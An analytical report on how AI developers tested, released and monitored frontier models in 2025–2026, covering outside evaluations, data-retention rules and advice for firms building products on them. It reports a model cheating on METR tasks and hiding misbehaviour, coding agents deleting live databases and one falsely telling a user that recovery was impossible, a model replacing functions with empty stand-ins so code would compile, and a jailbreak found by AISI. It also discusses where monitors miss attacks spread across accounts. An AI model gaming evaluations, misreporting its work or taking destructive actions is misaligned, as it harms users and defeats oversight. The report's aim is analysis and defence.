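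The reports about GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some staff apparently wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further, which isn't the same as wanting more safety tests. Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the launch was not a direct result of the code red.

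OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on launch day in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card describes the safety measures as largely the same as for earlier GPT-5 models. Reusing measures is a legitimate way to save time if the new model differs little from the old one, but the developer has to test the new model to find out whether it does.

For the 2026 models, the public evidence comes more from outside evaluators than from unhappy employees. OpenAI describes the testing of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and ran a preview before making the models generally available. That claim about effort would be easier to judge if it included the number of weeks spent on testing.

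Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received. OpenAI says its own outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

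Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, and that no developer should make such a decision alone. It acknowledges that the repairs may well have been good, and that OpenAI had other protections, including monitoring and account bans. Nobody has reported that the launch date prevented the retest. But OpenAI could have sent AISI a working copy and waited, rather than launching when it did. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called the published tests of GPT-5.5 "pretty thin", though he thought the model was far enough from being dangerous that this didn't matter much.

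### What outside evaluators get to see

AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. Developers seldom publish how long outsiders had access in total, so the table below mixes lengths of access with publication dates. The details on GPT-5 come from Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, and those on Mythos Preview come from *METR*, a summary of that model's system card, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

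| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | What it saw | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release | A version before release | Misuse by people |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | METR | Review published five weeks after release | Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk | Anything in time for the launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Access before release | A snapshot from before release | Risks other than autonomy and AI research |
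| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Findings published six days after the announcement | The restricted model | Safeguards for a public release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Six hours to find a universal jailbreak | Safeguards before OpenAI's repairs | Whether the repairs worked |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI | A "brief initial testing window" | Fable's new safeguards | Whether its partial jailbreak could succeed |
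| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No length given | The final version, and one without safeguards | A reliable measure of capability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before release | Nothing | Everything |

Results from outside evaluators seem to arrive earlier than they used to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports with their dates. The report on GPT-4o came out about twelve weeks after the model's launch, but those on GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 came out on launch day. A launch-day report helps customers, but it can affect the release only if the developer saw the findings while it still had time to act on them.

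METR (2026) examined Anthropic's written argument about Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version of a report dated 11 February, six days after the model's release. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. Outside criticism like this can improve the company's reasoning and may help with the next model, but customers had been using Opus 4.6 for five weeks by the time METR published its review.

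Good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

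METR takes no payment for this work, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about Sol. According to METR, both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

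OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had shared the incidents with METR, which took this as a sign that the company would catch something worse. A later model that appeared much better behaved could worry METR more, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Checking for that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, so a longer test before launch wouldn't settle the question.

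The Mythos 5.1 case has more to do with a developer's freedom to choose or exclude testers than with the length of a test. According to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined to give AISI the model before its release on 1 September, though it gave access to similar US organisations. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had earlier given government researchers models at several stages of development. Anthropic says METR did test 5.1. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before its release that same week. Anthropic hadn't explained its decision when ITPro published, so there is no good reason to blame the launch date.

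### System cards that arrive late

According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, on 2 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, both before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a separate system card.

A developer that publishes its card late may have finished every test and still been editing the text, but customers can't tell whether it did. Writing up the results before a launch also forces somebody to notice when a result is missing or belongs to an older version, and a developer that publishes the card late loses that check when it is most rushed.

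The main 2026 releases had cards on launch day, and the signs of haste now appear in the corrections. OpenAI added details of GPT-5.5's API safeguards the day after release. Almost three weeks after Astra's launch, it corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Publishing corrections is good practice, and a company that never made any would look more suspicious. A correction is more serious if the corrected result could have changed the decision to release, which a health score probably couldn't.

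Anthropic had to make a bigger change to Fable 5's card after two days. It had launched the model with a safeguard that reduced the quality of answers on work that could speed up frontier AI development, and users weren't told when this happened. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic changed the safeguard so that users would know when it applied, then rewrote the card to match. Showing the design to a few outside researchers before launch would probably have revealed the problem, which more weeks of looking for jailbreaks wouldn't have caught.

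### Releasing early behind broad blocks

A developer can block a model's most dangerous subjects and release it without finishing every test. Anthropic said it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

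This saves time because a broad block is easier to test than a narrow one. For a narrow block, the developer has to show that its classifier can tell apart requests that may look almost identical. To block most of biology, the developer only needs a classifier that recognises biology. It still has to test for misuse, because attackers can try to disguise their requests, but it can postpone the hardest part of that testing.

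Blocking a whole subject works when the danger is confined to it and a less capable model can safely answer instead. It does much less about a model's own conduct, and it doesn't shorten the testing for reckless behavior. An agent may delete the wrong files while working on an ordinary program, and blocking ordinary programming would leave little to sell. In its card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model behind Fable sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and seemed to know that they were transgressive.

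Some repairs also cover only one way of reaching the model. Anthropic found that some of the new model's responses to people talking about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and it largely dealt with this by changing the model's standing instructions on claude.ai. A firm that uses the API writes its own instructions, so its users wouldn't automatically get that repair. Before launch, somebody needs to retest the model as each group of customers will receive it, which is easy to forget when a repair to the developer's own app comes late in the schedule.

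Broad blocks postpone part of the safety review until after the launch. When Anthropic narrows a block, as it did with Fable 5.1 and 5.2, it gives the public access to capabilities it had withheld. That is also a release decision, and it needs new misuse tests even if the model hasn't changed. There may be no launch date to meet by then, but paying customers are already complaining about the blocks.

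## Agreeing monitoring and data terms with enterprise customers

After a model goes on sale, its developer learns much of what testing missed by watching how customers use it. The developer needs records to do that, and many banks, law firms and software companies don't want it to keep any.

These customers often ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but some misuse looks harmless when each request is checked separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either question could come from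 an employee doing their job.

Comparing each user's requests over time can reduce false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has 100,000 business users, one in ten of them asks about any given sensitive subject each month, and an attack involves five such subjects. A monitor that flags everyone who asks about one particular subject would flag 10,000 people. If the subjects were unrelated, a monitor that compares each user's requests over the month and flags only those who asked about all five would flag one innocent user (100,000 × 0.1⁵ = 1).

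In practice the subjects are related, because a security engineer may raise all five in a week. The monitor will therefore flag many engineers, and somebody has to read their conversations to tell them from attackers. So the developer wants stored records both to find the pattern and to judge whether it comes from an attacker.

Records also let a developer check for damage after its own mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says Anthropic found that for eleven months the contractors who rate its models' answers had used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The same fault had stopped the system from logging flags. About 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic had kept transcripts, which zero retention would have ruled out, so it could search them with another classifier. It found no evidence of worrying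 misuse.

Customers also have good reasons not to let a supplier keep their data. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Strict rules may also govern who can see legal advice or reports on the safety of a drug. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data and allows companies to store it if they have a legal basis, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too sweeping when it reports that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. But a bank that has promised its clients that no outsider will keep their data would break that promise by letting a supplier store it, even if the GDPR allows the storage.

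Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Global Security Mag that thousands of mundane interactions can together reveal extraordinarily sensitive information. His concern follows from the developer's own argument for monitoring, because comparing a month of requests to spot an attack can also reveal a customer's planned merger.

### Who holds the keys and who sees an alert

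| Arrangement | Who holds the encryption keys | Who sees an alert | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stores the records | The developer or a cloud company, or the customer in some contracts | The developer, whose reviewers can read the flagged text | The developer |
| Zero data retention | Nobody, since there is no lasting record | The developer, for one request at a time | The developer can block a request or restrict the account |
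| Customer stores the records and software scans them | The customer | The customer, with the text, and the developer, without it | The customer investigates, and the developer can still enforce its terms |
| Private inference | The customer and the sealed hardware that runs the model | Whoever the software's design allows | Depends on the design |

When the developer stores the records, it keeps each prompt and answer for a fixed period while automated systems look for patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the period at 30 days, after which the company deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. One of a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged data, and each access goes into a log that reviewers can't alter. OpenAI also keeps API records for up to 30 days by default, so this is the usual arrangement,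 and customers have to apply for zero retention.

Under zero retention, the developer processes a request and then discards the text, with a few exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster.

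With customer storage, Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns and the customer judges them. The records go into the customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under keys the customer holds. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, performs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds a possible attack, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the records.

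OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share the text. In another variant, OpenAI stores the encrypted records itself and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys to records on its servers. A buyer who picks this variant should check that the contract includes this promise.

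The customer has to trust the scanning software to send out only alerts, and the developer has to trust that nobody deletes the records before the scan. Neither can fully check this, and an intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might be able to delete the records first.

All these arrangements protect text after the model has answered. While the model processes a prompt, the text is normally readable on the computers running the model. Private inference is meant to hide the text from the developer even then, and Metz reports that OpenAI was testing an early version in November 2026. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI privacy team, describes the main techniques in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. With confidential computing, a chip processes data in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets the customer check which software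 is running there before sending anything.

A classifier could run inside the sealed area and refuse dangerous requests. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are awkward for safety staff because the developer may need to change a classifier immediately to stop a new attack, and somebody has to decide whether a customer who approved the earlier version must approve the new one first.

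### From June to November 2026

Anthropic introduced its retention rule on 9 June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would keep prompts and answers from these models, and from later ones with similar abilities, for 30 days, and it promised not to train on them. Subscribers to its consumer plans noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated, and that they couldn't opt out. They could keep the old terms only by staying on older models.

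Customers complained on social media, and some large companies limited their use of the models. According to Global Security Mag, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the latest model in its products. Nvidia used Anthropic's models only for less sensitive work and its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

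None of these measures amounts to dropping Anthropic, and Nvidia has its own models to promote. But a company might pay for the most capable model to do sensitive work, so Anthropic probably minded losing this business.

Security specialists disagreed about the complaints. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that they reminded him of the early outcry over cloud storage. He said that companies already log their email and databases, and that they can run an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on their own computers if 30 days is too long. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs said that developers can't build adequate safeguards without logs and have little to gain by offering true zero retention. He was right that logs matter, but OpenAI evidently thought it had something to gain by offering zero retention.

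Anthropic kept the rule narrow. It said it wouldn't impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and as of November Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Fable and Mythos. This gave customers a capable model on the old terms, but it also left out the models that attackers were already using. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable was new, so its absence isn't surprising, but a zero-retention account on Opus still had the blind spot the rule was supposed to remove.

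In mid-August Anthropic defended the rule in a risk report quoted by Axios. The company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Engadget describes this as Anthropic naming its own stance a risk factor, though the statement comes from a safety document published ten weeks before the prospectus. The statement is more informative than most risk factors because it identifies a specific decision that the company expected to cost it money.

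OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic. On 19 August, days after the risk report, it announced that it would keep offering zero retention on its most capable models to eligible business and API customers, though not to ChatGPT subscribers. It previewed Private Safety Processing as the way to do this safely. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, so the rule's stated purpose was unlikely to be a pretext. The companies disagreed about whether the developer had to hold the records.

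On 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer-storage system described above. EFS was still twelve weeks away, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable in the meantime. This meant it no longer required stored records from some of its largest customers, less than three weeks after calling those records essential.

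OpenAI's announcement probably didn't prompt the design of EFS. Metz notes that Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was working on such a system, and 13 days is too short to consult 100 companies. The temporary waiver is harder to justify on safety grounds, because one of Anthropic's main arguments for keeping records was that criminals steal the credentials of respectable companies. A customer's good reputation doesn't protect against this. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several of them only by comparing many requests. Still, the waiver covers only an eligible customer's internal applications, unless Anthropic has agreed terms for a product built on Claude. Classifiers continue to check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

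Anthropic began rolling out an early version of EFS on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading. The company doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. A small law firm with the same duty of confidentiality as a large one may therefore still have to choose between letting Anthropic hold the records and using an older model.

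### What EFS keeps and what it gives up

EFS can still find patterns that build up over many sessions at one company, including signs of stolen credentials, which it may catch better than review by Anthropic would. A reviewer at Anthropic sees only that unusual activity has started on an engineer's account at three in the morning, while the employer can call the engineer and ask. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to deal with alerts. Plenty of companies don't have a team on duty all night, though a bank probably does.

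The system is weakest when the customer is the attacker. In an invented example, the software flags 1,000 suspicious patterns in a month, and 50 of them are real attacks. In 45 of those, the customer is honest and somebody has stolen a key or misused their position. In the other five, the customer is the attacker and learns from the alert that somebody has noticed. If honest customers investigate 80% of their alerts in time, they stop 36 attacks. The other 14 continue, including the five by customers themselves.

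The developer knows about all 1,000 alerts but can't tell which 50 are real. It could suspend every flagged account, which would stop all the attacks but would also cut off innocent users in the other 950 cases. If it could read the text, its reviewers could look for the 50 themselves. A deadline for investigating alerts would help with the nine attacks that honest customers missed. The developer needs a right to suspend an account, or to demand the records, without the customer's agreement to deal with the remaining five.

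OpenAI's published terms let it withdraw zero retention for a particular customer on particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read what its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an honest company but gives a dishonest one time to stop and move elsewhere.

Customer storage also makes it harder to connect events at different companies. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five firms and asks about the same sensitive subject through each, no single firm's records contain the whole pattern. Anthropic says that EFS provides the safety of monitoring "across time and accounts", and the company may be able to compare the alerts it receives. But it can't compare requests that each look too innocent to trigger an alert.

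Anthropic could also find it harder to improve the software. When its reviewers read flagged text, they learn which alerts were false and what new attacks look like. Under EFS, the customer's staff learn this instead, and Anthropic finds out only if they pass it on. Anthropic could use the contract to ask them to report whether each alert was real, without revealing any of the text.

The announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI don't give detection rates for the new systems. Anthropic calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art", but a buyer can't learn from that how many attacks they would catch, or whether they would catch as many as when Anthropic holds the records. For a fair comparison, outside testers would stage the same attacks, with permission, through accounts with customer storage and accounts with provider storage. They would count how many attacks the software flagged, how many a person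 stopped and how long that took. Some attacks should run across several customers, and some should go through a customer that ignores its alerts, because customer storage is most likely to do worse in those cases.

Customers also give something up. An EFS customer has 30 days of records in its cloud account, which a thief could steal or a court could demand, whereas zero data retention leaves no lasting records. EFS therefore doesn't meet the needs of a law firm that wants no records at all. CX Today quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which may be true of privacy from Anthropic's own staff but doesn't account for the risks of keeping these records.

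### Identity checks by sales channel

A developer that can read less of its customers' traffic depends more on knowing who those customers are. An alert marked "cyber, high severity" probably means something different at a hundred-year-old bank than at a company that registered last month. In June 2026, *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described a near-total absence of identity checks around frontier models. Anthropic has since introduced its verification scheme for security work, but most customers never go through it, and the company has told investors that its checks vary by sales channel.

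| Route | Who can identify the person typing | Where the records for Fable sit by default |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | Anthropic, as far as an account and a payment card allow | Anthropic |
| API access bought from Anthropic | The customer, while Anthropic knows the firm | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | The customer, while the cloud company holds the account | The cloud company |
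| Another firm's product | That firm, or its own customer | Depends on how the firm buys access |

Developers check a business most closely when it asks for special terms. OpenAI approves each zero-retention customer individually and then makes the customer responsible for its users' conduct. Anthropic confirms that an organisation is eligible before giving it EFS. These checks apply to the organisation, so they don't reveal which employee is using the key or whether someone has stolen it.

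Under terms agreed with Anthropic, the makers of certain products built on Claude can offer zero retention on Fable to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic may then have neither a user's text nor the user's name. A developer that allows this should at least require the product's maker to check its customers as carefully as the developer would, and to be able to cut off one user without shutting down the whole product.

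### What to settle in the contract

| Subject | The buyer should ask | The developer's safety team should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Where do they sit, for how long, and who could force us to hand them over? | Will we know if somebody deletes records before a scan? |
| Keys | Who else can decrypt our data, including the cloud company? | Does scanning stop if the customer changes or withdraws a key? |
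| Alerts | Who on our staff will read them at night? | How soon must the customer investigate, and will it tell us whether the alert was real? |
| Human review | When can the developer's staff read our text, and will they tell us? | What evidence entitles us to ask for the text, and what can we do if the customer refuses? |
| Suspension | Can one false alarm cut off the whole company, and how do we appeal? | Can we suspend an account before the customer replies? |
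| Users | Are we liable for what our own customers do with the model? | Who has checked the identity of the people using it? |
| Evidence | Has anyone independent confirmed that the software sends out only alerts? | How many staged attacks does it catch, compared with records we hold ourselves? |
| Changes | How much notice do we get before the terms change? | Can we change them at once after a serious incident? |

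The two sides will find it hardest to agree on how much notice the developer must give before changing the terms. Palantir asked Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to end zero retention. A customer that has built its systems around a promise can't replace them in a week, as Anthropic's customers found in June. But a developer that gives up the right to look at customer data under any circumstances can't investigate if evidence of misuse emerges later. A sensible contract would require several months' notice for a change of general policy, but let the developer act immediately on the accounts involved when there are signs of a serious attack.

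## Building a product on a new model

A firm that builds a product on a frontier model takes over part of the safety work. The developer tested the model before release, but with its own tools and instructions. If the firm connects the model to a live database, or offers it to customers the developer doesn't know, the firm has to test the result.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works for Anthropic. He is therefore describing his employer's model, but his account is unusually open about what went wrong.

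Zig programmers have to free memory by hand, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when they made mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth fixed the errors. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once.

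The trial on three files didn't reveal every problem. About two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with each other's unfinished work, because each could run commands that affected the others' files. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Some of Bun's own tests used enough resources to crash the computer, and he writes that instructions alone weren't enough to isolate them. He put hard limits on memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

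The project was feasible because Bun already had a test suite with more than 1.3 million checks on Linux. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the same ones on both versions. He merged the new code on 14 May, after every test passed and he confirmed that none were being skipped.

Even so, 19 things that had worked broke in the Rust version. In one case, a line of code ran in the version programmers use for testing but was missing from the version users get. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded that. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and he counts 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has.

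Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun. It switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, before that version had a numbered release. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

He puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, though that estimate is a guess. However, few firms have a million checks ready to use.

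Bun also had an advantage over most AI products because Sumner's team could test Fable's work for weeks before customers relied on it, and Bun doesn't need Fable to run. The newsletter writer Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner. That couldn't stop Bun from working. A product that sends every customer's request to a model gives customers answers that nobody has checked, and it stops working when the model is unavailable.

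### What the developer's review never saw

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent, made by Cursor and reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used to test changes. It deleted storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, using an access key with broad permissions.

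The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway recovered the data. It also added guardrails and widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion takes effect (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Anthropic could test how Opus 4.6 behaves with access keys in general, but not what would happen with this key on this system. At least four companies had some control over the outcome.

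| Company | What it controlled | What might have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's tendency to take destructive actions | Training the model to stop and ask before deleting storage |
| Cursor | What its agent can do without approval | Requiring a person to approve deletions |
| PocketOS | The permissions on its access keys | A key that worked only in the staging environment |
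| Railway | How it carries out a delete command | A waiting period, and backups stored elsewhere |

Railway's waiting period is the most dependable of these because it works no matter which model sends the command, and also when a tired employee does. But each company can reasonably blame the other three, and PocketOS's customers, the rental companies, had no control over any of it.

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and falsely reported that recovery was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

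Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation was a sensible fix, but it protected only Replit's customers. Someone using other firms' agents and cloud services could still make the same mistake, as PocketOS found.

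A product also brings in users whom the developer hasn't checked. Ransomware criminals used Cursor's agent, running Claude Sonnet, against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026, according to research described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* puts the number at seven. The agent sometimes failed to do what the attackers wanted, but they kept using it.

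Cursor was better placed than Anthropic to notice these users, because it ran the accounts and the agent. A firm that resells a model's abilities therefore needs its own way to spot and ban abusers, and a contact at the developer who can act on what it finds.

### From a first trial to full use

Suppose a software firm wants to build an agent that handles refunds for online shops. It has been using an older model to draft replies, and a new one seems good enough to deal with customers directly.

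The firm should start by testing the new model on its own tasks. It could take 200 past refund requests, including fraudulent and confusing ones, and compare the model's decisions with those of experienced staff. It should also test cheaper models. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its most capable generally available model for technical work, but recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

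Some large firms do run such trials. The trading firm IMC tried Fable 5 on its own trading-analysis tests, and The Decoder reports that the model passed almost all of them. A firm deciding whether to use the model for its own trades would mostly want to know which tests it failed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, praising the model's "autonomy and reliability" after early testing. His statement contains no failure rate, so it is much less useful to another buyer than Sumner's list of 19 regressions.

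The trial should measure the cost of a finished task, which can fall even when the price per token rises. Axios reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models at launch, and that the company argued it could still be cheaper per task. In an invented example, the old model costs 10 cents per refund request and settles 60% of them, the new one costs 20 cents and settles 80%, and a person handles the rest at $4 each. The average cost per request falls from $1.70 to $1.00. The saving is real only if the new model settles cases correctly, because a wrongly approved refund also counts as settled until somebody checks it.

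Prices also change after a trial. The tokens Sumner used would cost about $89,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, mostly because rereading text the model has already processed has become much cheaper. A firm that rejected a model as too expensive in June might decide differently in December.

Next the firm chooses what the agent is allowed to do. A refund agent has to look up orders and issue refunds up to a limit, but it doesn't need to delete customer records. If it handles 10,000 requests a day and tries to delete a record once in every 10,000, the firm will see about one attempt a day. A model that made this mistake half as often would still make it about every other day. An access key without permission to delete would block every attempt, and the firm can set one up without waiting for a better model.

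Requiring a person to approve actions also helps, but less than it seems to. Someone who approves 300 harmless actions in a morning will probably stop reading them, so the firm should require approval only for the few actions it can't undo.

The firm then has to test the whole product, with its real instructions and tools and a copy of its data. In some tests, people should try to cheat, for instance by hiding instructions to the agent in an uploaded receipt. The developer's system card lists the model's known faults, which are good things to test. The tests should run on the version customers will get, as Bun's vanishing line of code showed.

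Switching gradually catches some of the faults that tests missed. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes wrong in an unexpected way. If the firm moves 1% of its 10,000 daily requests to the new model, it has only a 10% chance of seeing the fault on the first day, and would need 30 days for a 95% chance. If it moves 10% of requests, it would need three days. A one-day trial on 1% of users therefore checks little more than whether the product runs. The firm also has to keep the old model running throughout the switch so that it can go back within minutes.

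It also needs a fallback for two situations. The first is when the developer's classifiers block a request. Anthropic's own apps automatically pass most blocked cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, but firms that use the API must set this up themselves. A refund agent will rarely trigger the fallback, but a product for hospital laboratories might trigger it often, and a model that the firm may never have tested would then do much of the work for its users.

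In the second case, the model disappears altogether, as Fable did for a time in June. Another model from the same developer is the easiest replacement, but it won't help if the developer ends the contract. A firm whose product must keep running should keep a second supplier's model working in it and run its tests on both models, which means paying every month for a backup it may never use. A small firm might reasonably accept a few days' outage instead.

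The last step is to record incidents, starting on the first day of the trial. Each record should include the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions at the time, every action it took, and what the firm changed afterwards. The agent's own explanation isn't a substitute for these records. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone for good. If the firm has negotiated zero data retention, its own logs may be the only record.

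The developer still has duties that the firm can't take over. Only the developer can repair the model, and it should warn customers about known faults and give notice before it changes a model or its classifiers. The firm is responsible for permissions, who uses the product, and checking that the model and product work together. If a contract omits one of these duties, each side will probably assume the other is handling it.

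### How builders press on the developer

When a company has prepared its own launch around a new model, the model's developer knows that the company has advertising booked and staff waiting. Anthropic published praise from early customers along with Fable 5, so those companies had finished testing and approved their comments before launch day. A delay at that point would have embarrassed them as well as Anthropic.

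Builders can remove most of this pressure themselves. The refund firm could launch its product on the old model and switch when the new one passes its tests, without promising anyone a date.

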